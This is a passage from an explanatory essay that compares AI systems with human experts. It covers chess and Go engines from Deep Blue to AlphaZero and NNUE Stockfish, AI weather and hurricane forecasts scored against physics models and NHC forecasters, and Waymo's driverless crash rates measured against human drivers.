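In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, Kasparov complained that IBM was player, organiser, arbitrator and sponsor at once. He wanted a ten-game rematch under a neutral organiser, with records of ten earlier Deep Blue games to study beforehand. IBM also changed the program during the match. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, an article in the magazine BYTE, explains that after Deep Blue's 1996 defeat IBM made it possible to adjust the program's evaluation between games. The rules allowed this, but it meant that Kasparov was playing against both a machine and a team of experts who could correct it overnight.

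Kasparov suggested that a person had chosen some of Deep Blue's moves in the second game. IBM denied it and later published the logs. Schaeffer and Plaat give a simpler explanation for the move that surprised him most. As Deep Blue searched deeper, the score of its first choice fell, so it spent about 15 minutes on the move and found a better one.

Even under perfect conditions, a six-game match is weak evidence of which player is stronger. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning the match. Later results are better evidence. In 2002 and 2003 Kasparov and his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew three matches between them against commercial programs. In 2005 the chess computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, 5½–½. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in the last major match between a person and a computer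 on equal terms. Chess programs were therefore probably level with the best players for several years after 1997 before they moved clearly ahead.

### How the older chess programs worked

A chess program looks ahead through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. When it reaches the limit of its search, it scores each final position with an evaluation function. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the one in Stockfish 8, whose design resembled Deep Blue's:

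v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ measures a feature of the position s, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure or the safety of the king, and each w is the weight of that feature. Experts chose the features and set the weights partly by hand. The formula is reliable only in quiet positions, so the program first plays out any pending captures.

The program then works backwards from the scores, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves most of the work. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it at least one pawn ahead, whatever the opponent does. If it then finds a reply to move B that leaves it two pawns behind, it can abandon B without examining any other replies, because B is already worse than A.

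A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Looking ahead three moves by each side without pruning would mean scoring 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. With pruning, the program needs to score only about 86,000 at best, if it always examines the best moves first. Programmers therefore put great effort into rules of thumb for guessing which moves to try first.

A search of this kind misses anything beyond its limit. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue also missed the draw that Kasparov overlooked in the second game, because the draw was a few moves too deep for its search.

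### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

This design failed at Go because a Go position has far more legal moves than a chess position, and nobody could write a good formula for who was ahead. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years and that experts expected even grandmaster-level play to take at least another decade.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's neural networks on the moves of strong human players and then on games the program played against itself. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee Sedol, a much stronger player with 18 international titles, predicted that he would win by a landslide. AlphaGo beat him 4–1, losing only the fourth game.

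Lee had less reason to complain than Kasparov, but he had only the games against Fan to study, and the program had improved greatly since then. It also ran on far more hardware than an ordinary player could obtain. Five games are again too few to be conclusive, since a player facing an equal opponent would win at least four of them about 19% of the time.

Later results removed these doubts. In January 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games, and in May it beat the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, won 100–0 against the same version that had beaten Lee. The games used the time limits of the Lee match, and AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 TPUs while the older version ran on 48.

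### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It has no hand-built evaluation. Instead, a neural network with parameters θ takes a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p gives a probability for every move, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parameters start at random values, so both outputs are useless at first.

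The program then plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows a path from the current position to one that the search has not yet evaluated. At every step along the path it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times simulations have tried it, and the constant c controls how much the search explores. The sum is the total number of visits to all the moves available in that position.

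Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a Q of 0.10, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. Move B has a lower Q of 0.05 and a lower probability of 0.1, but only 4 visits, so its total is 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.25. The next simulation tries B because its total is higher. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so if its results stay poor, the search returns to A.

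At the end of each simulation, the network evaluates the new position, and the search updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the share of visits that each move received forms a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually much better than the network's initial probabilities. In one set of ratings for AlphaGo Zero, the network scored 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search.

When the game ends, the program records the result z as −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

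l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gives v = 0.2 in a game that its side goes on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. If the search gives two moves 80% and 20% while the network gives them 50% each, the term is 0.69, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.50 if the network matched the search. The last term, with a different constant c, discourages very large parameters. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which provide better targets for further training.

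AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. It used 5,000 TPUs, so the short time reflects enormous computing power as well as an efficient method. Silver and colleagues tested whether human examples would have helped the self-taught AlphaGo Zero by training a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

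### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second in its match with Stockfish, which examined 70 million. It could manage with fewer because its network directed the search to a few promising lines. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging position evaluations also helped. A neural network misjudges some positions badly, and alpha-beta search can carry the largest error through to the final choice of move, whereas errors tend to cancel in an average.

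Chess programmers, including Stockfish's co-creator Tord Romstad, objected to the conditions. The match used a year-old version of Stockfish with too little memory for its number of processors. The fixed minute per move also prevented Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions. DeepMind published a longer match in the journal *Science* in 2018, with more memory for Stockfish and three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero still won, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. Its share of the points fell from 64% to about 57%, so the critics were probably right that the first match had exaggerated its lead.

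Stockfish then added a neural network. Programmers had long failed to combine networks with alpha-beta search, because networks evaluated positions too slowly for the search to go deep enough. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu solved this for shogi with a design called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Its inputs record which piece stands on which square. A move changes only a few of them, so the program can update its previous calculation with a few additions and subtractions instead of starting again. The network is also small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor.

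Stockfish's developers adopted the design in 2020. They trained the network on scores from Stockfish's own searches, so that it learned to estimate the result of a search without running it. They reported that the new version, Stockfish 12, won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11. By 2024 they had removed the hand-built evaluation. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, won the main engine championship in 2019, but Stockfish has dominated the event since adopting a network.

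This history complicates the bitter lesson because, although learning replaced human knowledge in evaluating positions, Stockfish's search still relies on rules of thumb that chess programmers developed over decades. The strongest program is therefore a hybrid, and more specialised than AlphaZero. This mildly supports the specialist claim, though AlphaZero was a general method and not a general model.

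### Elo ratings and the gap between engines and people

The Elo system puts results like these on a single scale. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76. AlphaZero's result in the longer match with Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 50 points.

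The formula can work well among players who have met the same opponents. In a tournament of Go programs, AlphaGo Zero earned a rating of 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858. The difference of 327 points implies that AlphaGo Zero would win 87 games in 100. In a separate 100-game match between the two, it won 89.

Stockfish, the best chess engine, is rated 718 points above Carlsen, the best human player, based on the earlier figures of 3600 (a conservative estimate for today's Stockfish) and 2882. Since 10^(718/400) is about 62, Carlsen's expected score is 1/63, or 0.016, per game. Over 100 games, he could expect about three draws and 97 losses.

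No one has measured that 1.6%, because engines and people earn their ratings in separate pools. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines, but it would change the predicted score against Carlsen. Measuring the distance between the two scales would require many serious games between engines and people, and such games are now rare. A grandmaster who played only to draw might also do better than the formula implies.

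Handicap games give a rough check on the gap between engines and top players. In January 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a head start in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo still won 2½–1½, and engines have improved a great deal since then. The size of the gap is uncertain, but it is clearly large.

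### What happened to human players and mixed teams

People kept playing both games, barring engines from their competitions but using them for training. Fan Hui rose from 633rd in the world to around 300th within months of losing to AlphaGo, and he said that playing it had made him better. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated". In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players since 1950 and found that play had improved markedly after AlphaGo and that players were trying more new moves. However, they used a Go program to judge quality, so players who had only memorised the openings that programs prefer would also score higher.

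For a while, people and engines together played the best chess. Kasparov introduced this form of the game, called advanced chess, in 1998. A month after beating Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computers, he drew 3–3 with him when both had them, which suggests that the engines cancelled much of his advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which engine to consult and which of its suggestions to examine.

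That result, which many writers took as a model for work in general, depended on engines having weaknesses that a person could notice and correct, and those became rarer. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so if an engine can already draw unaided, the results cannot show whether its human partner contributed anything. The period in which people clearly improved on the best chess engines' choices seems to have lasted about a decade after engines caught up with them.

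### Breadth and unusual opponents

A match measures strength at one game. AlphaZero is narrower than playing three games can make it seem, because it used a separate network for each, although the algorithm and nearly all its settings were the same. The chess network takes an 8 × 8 board as input and assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network takes a 19 × 19 board and has 362 possible moves. The chess network therefore cannot take a Go position as input.

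MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, uses a more general method. AlphaZero needs the exact rules to work out the position after each move in its search. MuZero instead learns to predict the consequences that matter for its choice (the rewards, the likely result and the promising moves). It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also set records on Atari video games without being given a simulator to search with. But DeepMind again trained a separate network for each game. These programs are good evidence that one learning method can produce many specialists, but no general model with comparable training took part, so they are not evidence about whether a specialist would beat one.

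Match results also come from a limited range of opponents. Strong players mostly reach positions that other strong players would recognise, and self-play covers only the positions that the program's own moves lead to. A program trained through self-play can therefore learn skills in an odd order. Beginners at Go learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them much later in training than many subtler ideas.

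In the game that Lee Sedol won against AlphaGo, his 78th move was one that the program had given about a 1-in-10,000 chance of a person playing. AlphaGo responded badly and lost. Lee found the move under time pressure, but researchers have since beaten stronger Go programs repeatedly by training opponents to find positions that the programs misjudge. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory over the older AlphaGo could not have revealed a weakness of that kind, because the older program was trained to play good Go rather than to look for such positions.

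## Weather forecasts scored against what happened

A forecasting centre can compare a weather forecast with the weather that followed, at thousands of places every day, and calculate how far off it was, though the result is not a clear win or loss as in chess. Meteorologists call this verification and had been doing it for decades before the current AI models arrived, so the models entered a field with agreed tests and long records of earlier scores.

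### How meteorologists score a forecast

The simplest way to score a forecast is to compare it with an instrument reading, such as the wind speed at an airport. Instruments are sparse over oceans and deserts, so centres also use an analysis, which is an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment that blends observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model. A reanalysis applies one such method to decades of old observations. The AI models described here were mostly trained on ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An analysis covers the whole map but smooths out anything smaller than its grid spacing, so a model can score well against an analysis and still score badly against the wind gauge on a particular hill.

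For a single forecast of something like temperature, the usual score is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)² ),

where f is the forecast value, o is the observed value and n is the number of comparisons. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees give an RMSE of about 2.4, while their plain average is 2, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. This has an awkward side effect. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls on one town and none on its neighbour. A forecast that puts the rain over the wrong town is 10 mm out in both places, so its RMSE is 10. A forecast of 5 mm for each town has an RMSE of only 5, although neither town had that weather. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore tend to blur whatever it cannot place exactly, and blurring weakens the most violent weather.

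Centres also issue ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of an ensemble indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the whole set at once. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, define it as

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where y is the observed value and F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z. The term 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose an ensemble gives even chances of a wind of 4 or 8 metres per second, and the wind turns out to be 8. Between 4 and 8, F is 0.5 and the other term is 0, so the score is 0.5² × 4, or 1. A single forecast of 6 would score 2, which is simply its error. If the wind had been 6, the single forecast would have scored a perfect 0 and the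 ensemble 1.

Some months are harder to forecast than others, so meteorologists also calculate skill, the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

The baseline may be a rival model or climatology, the normal range of weather for the place. A skill of zero means the forecast did no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means it did worse.

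### How a learned model makes a forecast

In 2023 Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast roughly matched ECMWF's main physics-based forecast while using a negligible amount of computing power. Newer models have overtaken both. ECMWF built its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and has run it operationally since February 2025 alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). An ensemble version followed in July 2025.

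*AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes how the single-forecast version works. The network takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier. Each state includes temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels, and surface quantities such as soil moisture. The network condenses this data onto a coarser grid of 40,320 points, passes it through 16 layers that combine information from neighbouring regions, and expands the result into a prediction for six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as the present state and repeats the process. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these steps and about two and a half minutes on one graphics chip.

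The model first learned to predict a single six-hour step, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022. In longer forecasts, each step's output is the next step's input, so errors carry forward. In the second phase, the model was therefore trained to forecast from its own output, starting with one step and increasing to 12, or three days. This phase used ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022.

Nothing in this procedure enforces the laws of physics, so earlier versions of AIFS sometimes forecast negative rainfall, or more rain from showers than in total. They also produced too much drizzle and too little heavy rain. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that turns negative rainfall into zero and predicts showers as a fraction of the total, and rain forecasts improved by up to 12%. This use of domain knowledge clearly helped, but for the upper atmosphere, most of that version's improvement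 came from more training data, which is consistent with the bitter lesson.

AIFS still depends on the physics-based IFS for its training data and for the analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere's current state that starts every forecast. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when they started the first version of AIFS from the analysis of an upgraded IFS, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. The upgrade had changed the statistical properties of the data, and they had to train AIFS further on samples from the new system. AIFS has replaced only the part of IFS that steps the atmosphere forward in time, so IFS deserves part of the credit when AIFS forecasts score better than its own.

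### AIFS against the physics-based model

ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS had errors 5 to 15% lower than IFS for most variables, at the surface and higher up, in forecasts of up to 15 days. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, put the improvement for rain at about 10%, which makes an AIFS rain forecast for six days ahead about as good as an IFS forecast for five to five and a half days ahead. AIFS also made fewer large temperature errors, especially in calm winter weather. IFS had itself improved recently, with an upgrade in November 2024 that gave its ensemble its largest single improvement in the upper atmosphere since 2011.

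AIFS was much better than IFS at predicting where tropical cyclones would go, but it underestimated their strength. Its grid is also coarser, with points 31 km apart, compared with 9 km for IFS. ECMWF still considers IFS indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system. Record-breaking extremes need separate tests because season-long averages show little about how well a model predicts them.

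Kocsis and Baran got the opposite result for wind when they compared the two ensembles with readings from 9,246 weather stations between mid-September and the end of November 2025. The CRPS of AIFS was about 4% worse than IFS's at every range from one to 15 days. Both ensembles did worse than a simple climatology made from the last 50 readings at each station. A forecast for a whole grid square captures little of the effect that a valley or a row of buildings has on a nearby wind gauge.

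Simple statistics can correct much of this. For each station, Kocsis and Baran replaced the ensemble with a bell curve cut off at zero, since wind speed cannot be negative. The curve's centre depended linearly on the ensemble mean and its variance on the ensemble variance, with coefficients fitted to the previous 60 days. This correction made far more difference than the choice between the AI and physics-based systems, and with it both beat climatology for up to 11 days. IFS was significantly better for the first four days, but AIFS was level or very slightly ahead from day 5 to day 12.

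An earlier evaluation by AIFS's developers, which also used station readings, had found the AIFS ensemble better at forecasting wind in the tropics and the northern hemisphere. Kocsis and Baran point out that this evaluation covered different months and stations, and they think the coarser grid may partly explain why AIFS did worse in their own data. That seems plausible, because ECMWF's advisory committee noted that AIFS has a larger advantage in wind over flat ground, where a coarse grid loses less detail. Eleven weeks of data on one variable cannot overturn ECMWF's broader evaluation, but they are a good reason not to assume that wind forecasts for a given airport or wind farm will be "5 to 15% better".

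ECMWF introduced AIFS v2 in May 2026, together with the upgraded IFS. Clare and colleagues report that its wave height errors are about 10% lower than those of the new IFS, and that its snow cover is generally closer to observations. They also found that the single-forecast version reproduces the large-scale rising and sinking of air in the tropics, which the earlier version got wrong, though this did not directly improve its verification scores. A model can evidently score well while getting part of the atmosphere's circulation wrong, which matters to anyone using it for something the scores don't cover.

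### Hurricane forecasters against models in 2025

These comparisons are between models. The best evidence for comparing models with human experts comes from the US National Hurricane Center. Every six hours during a storm, the Center's forecasters predict the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at intervals up to five days ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct each storm's history, which they call the best track, and measure every forecast against it.

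The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scores the official forecasts and the main models on identical sets of cases. Forecasters have to publish before the newest run of most global models is ready, so they use the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position. The report scores the models in the same shifted form, so their forecasts use no later information than the forecasters had.

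The table gives average track errors in nautical miles (one is 1.85 km). "DeepMind" is the average of an ensemble from Google DeepMind's cyclone model, which was in its first season. The baseline is a simple program that uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, but no data on the surrounding atmosphere.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: baseline | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
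|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 41.0 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 88.8 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 191.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 377.2 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

At 48 hours in the Atlantic, the skill of the official forecast was 100 × (191.0 − 49.2) / 191.0, or 74%, and DeepMind's was 100 × (191.0 − 41.4) / 191.0, or 78%. Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind as slightly better from 12 to 72 hours, and the four-point gap does look slight, but DeepMind's error was 16% smaller than the official forecast's. Both descriptions are correct because the baseline's error is so large that any two good forecasts have similar skill.

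In the Atlantic, DeepMind led for the first three days of the forecast and was about level after that. In the eastern Pacific, it was level for the first day and then pulled ahead, with an error 27% smaller at four days. These opposite patterns have no obvious explanation and may partly be due to chance. The five-day figures rest on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them successive forecasts of the same storm. The comparison also omits the first few storms of the season in each ocean, because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available.

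Forecasters did better on intensity, meaning maximum wind speed. The official forecasts were about as accurate as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and better at every range in the eastern Pacific, by about 1 to 3 knots.

Storms that strengthen very quickly are the hardest to forecast and some of the most dangerous. The Center defines rapid intensification as a rise in maximum winds of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. To grade forecasts of it, Cangialosi and colleagues use the critical success index, which divides the number of correct forecasts, or hits, by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. If ten storms intensify rapidly and a forecaster predicts eight cases, five of them correctly, there are five hits, five misses and three false alarms, so the index is 5/13, or 0.38. The index ignores the many occasions when rapid intensification was neither predicted nor occurred.

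On this measure the forecasters beat the models in both oceans, and they also detected a larger share of the rapid intensification events. But the comparison pools the seasons from 2023 to 2025, and DeepMind's model ran only in 2025. The result is therefore good evidence that people outperformed the older models at predicting rapid intensification, but much weaker evidence that they would outperform DeepMind's.

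Compared with these forecasters, DeepMind's model was superhuman in 2025 at predicting where a storm would go at most forecast ranges, but not at predicting how strong it would be. The forecasters also had reconnaissance aircraft and the output of every other major model. The margins are much smaller than in chess, as one would expect when small errors in measuring the present atmosphere limit any forecast.

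### Why DeepMind's model predicts intensity better than AIFS

The usual explanation for poor intensity forecasts was a coarse grid. A global model can represent the large air currents that steer a storm, but the storm's strength depends on processes near its core. Meteorologists therefore used global models for the track and finer regional models for the wind speed.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single model, WeatherNext Cyclones, that predicts both the track and the intensity of a cyclone. Its grid spacing is 28 km, about the same as that of AIFS, so grid size cannot explain the difference between the two models. The training data is a more likely explanation. AIFS was trained on analyses, which smooth out the core of a storm. WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on global weather data and on expert records of nearly 5,000 historical storms, including their actual strength.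 Google DeepMind says that researchers do not yet fully understand how the model performs so well at this resolution.

ECMWF's correction to AIFS supports the idea that the missing information can be recovered. According to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, AIFS's intensity forecasts in 2025 were worse than simple climatology. In August 2026 ECMWF added a light statistical correction to the single-forecast version, which cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms. It has not yet extended the correction to the ensemble, which forecasters find more useful.

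Google DeepMind tested its model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and found a gain of more than a day over other leading models, so its three-day forecasts were as accurate as their two-day ones. The Center's figures for 2025 cover live forecasts. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's average track error at 72 hours was 66.5 nautical miles, about the same as the error of ECMWF's physics-based model at 49 hours. This 23-hour gain is very close to what the company reported. The gain over the human forecasters was smaller, about 9 hours in the Atlantic and 15 in the eastern Pacific.

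WeatherNext Cyclones complicates the specialist claim. It is specialised in the ordinary sense, since it does nothing but weather, but it is broader than the regional models that engineers built only for hurricanes. In the Atlantic, it predicted storm tracks better than those models at every range, and wind speed better at nearly every range. In the eastern Pacific, some regional models predicted wind speed better from 60 hours onward. The regional models are physics-based, so the comparison can't separate the effect of breadth from that of method. The result does fit the view, which Goldfeder and colleagues accept, that training on two related tasks helps when they share a lot of structure.

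### The 2026 season

DeepMind's lead in track forecasts grew in 2026. Its track errors at five days were up to 30% lower than those of the official forecast, but it only matched the official forecast on intensity. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a program that combines several models and corrects for their recent biases. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled these figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, and Lowry published them in his newsletter, Eye on the Tropics.

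The most publicised test was Hurricane Isaias, which struck the Florida panhandle on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), Lowry reports an analysis by the company HurriLab, which scored each ensemble's predicted storm positions much as the CRPS scores wind speeds. DeepMind's models came first, followed by the European and American AI ensembles, with the two physics-based ensembles a distant last. Three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

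By September Google was also running an experimental successor, WeatherNext 3, with an ensemble of 64 forecasts. HurriLab found that the current versions of DeepMind's model were almost equally accurate on Isaias, so the results for that storm are not evidence that the newest is better.

One storm is weak evidence, and another case from the same autumn favoured the physics-based models. Lowry's *New Area to Watch Over the Middle Atlantic this Week* (2026) reported that in mid-September DeepMind's ensemble suggested a disturbance might become the first Atlantic hurricane of the season, while physics-based models indicated that this was less likely. The first hurricane did not form until 7 October, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). An ensemble that gives an event some chance is not wrong merely because the event fails to happen, so meteorologists prefer to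 score a whole season.

The Atlantic had ten named storms in 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), but only Isaias became a hurricane, while the eastern Pacific had ten hurricanes, eight of them major. The season will therefore add little evidence about intensity forecasts in the Atlantic. NOAA's summary has no accuracy figures. The latest available are Franklin's preliminary figures from mid-October, which show DeepMind still ahead of the official track forecast in both oceans. The Center published its report on 2025 at the end of March 2026, so its final figures for 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027.

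### What the human forecast owes to the models

The official forecast is itself partly based on AI models, so these results don't cleanly compare people with a machine. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that forecasters began using AI models as guidance during the 2025 season, alongside their older tools. His example is Hurricane Melissa, one of three Category 5 storms that year, which hit Jamaica. The AI models settled early on its likely track and strength, and the forecasters could take that into account. Without those models, the official errors for 2025 might well have been larger.

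With Isaias, for example, the Center moved its predicted track east on 7 October as the AI models pointed farther east than many conventional ones (EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026). The new track still lay west of both DeepMind's average and HCCA's. The forecasters had moved part of the way towards the model that turned out to be closest.

If the Center's forecasters could see DeepMind's forecast, they could have copied it and matched its score. In 2025 they had good reason not to, because the model was new and nobody knew it would do so well. A more lasting reason is that they value consistency. Models can swing back and forth between runs, and an official forecast that did the same would make it hard to plan an evacuation. Lowry describes how DeepMind had by far the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii in September 2026,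 but at first jumped around much more than the official forecast. The Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, so part of DeepMind's lead comes from a difference in aims.

The forecasters' own contribution is hard to isolate. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official track error at 48 hours was 6% smaller than that of HCCA, an automatic blend of models, but some of that margin may have come from forecasters looking at DeepMind's output. A clean measurement would require forecasters to work without the AI models during a real hurricane, which no agency is likely to allow.

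DeepMind's model also depends on people. Human analysts compiled the storm records it learned from, and several of the Center's staff worked with Google on the research. Cangialosi, Martinez, Franklin and Hogsett co-wrote the scientific paper on the model, and Hogsett has since founded HurriLab. Most of the published comparisons therefore come from people with some connection to the model. This warrants mild caution, although a track error is a distance between two recorded positions and leaves little room for favouritism.

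Hogsett says that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but the Center's verification report contradicts this for storm tracks in 2025. His answer to whether AI will replace human forecasters is a "resounding 'no'". His case here is better because it rests on parts of the job that errors in position and wind speed do not measure, such as judging which of many new tools to trust.

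## Safety records of driverless cars and trucks

Developers can test a weather model on old records, but they can measure a driverless car's crash rate only by letting it drive. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Other American operators publish little or no mileage, so most of the evidence on driverless cars is about Waymo.

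### How a driverless car works and where it may go

The car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software combines their readings with a detailed map to work out where the car is and what surrounds it. It then predicts how nearby vehicles and people will move over the next few seconds, chooses a path, and turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats many times a second. Some developers now build parts of this software on general models.

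Each system has an operating domain, which is the set of places, roads, weather and speeds in which it may work. Engineers call a car Level 4 if it does all the driving, without supervision, inside such a domain. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere in any conditions, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Extending the domain to a new city takes preparation. Digital Journal reported in *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) that Waymo would map the streets for its planned German service and then test with specialist drivers at the wheel.

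When a driverless car meets something unusual, its software can request help interpreting the scene from a person at a remote centre while it continues to drive. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the cars are "highly automated" but have many people working behind the scenes. The crash record therefore reflects the work of both the software and its support staff.

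### Comparing a car's crashes with people's

Researchers calculate the percentage by which driverless cars' crash rate per mile is lower than the human rate, much as meteorologists calculate a forecast's skill. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the human rate, and Waymo explains its method on its safety pages.

The crash rates of driverless fleets and human drivers can be compared only if they count the same thing. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A driverless fleet's record counts its own cars, so it should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile. In the United States in 2022, that rate was 3.3 per million miles, while the rate of crashes was 1.9. Using the lower figure would make the driverless fleet look much worse than it is.

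Location matters too, because people crash more often in dense districts. Waymo uses police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, because the available figures for human mileage are annual averages.

Comparisons with human drivers must also account for unreported crashes. Companies have had to report even very minor contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, whereas people often don't report a dented bumper. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that injured somebody or set off an airbag. NHTSA estimates that even among injury crashes, 32% are never reported to the police,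 so for every 100 in police records there are about 147 in total (100/0.68). Waymo raises the human injury rate accordingly. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

### Waymo's results

Over the 271 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes in which an airbag went off was also 82% lower. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. These counts include every crash, whoever caused it.

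*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises two peer-reviewed studies of automated driving systems (ADS) by Waymo's researchers, which used similar methods. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The overall reduction has stayed near 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Reimer cautions that the software and vehicles keep changing, and that many of those miles were driven by versions no longer on the road.

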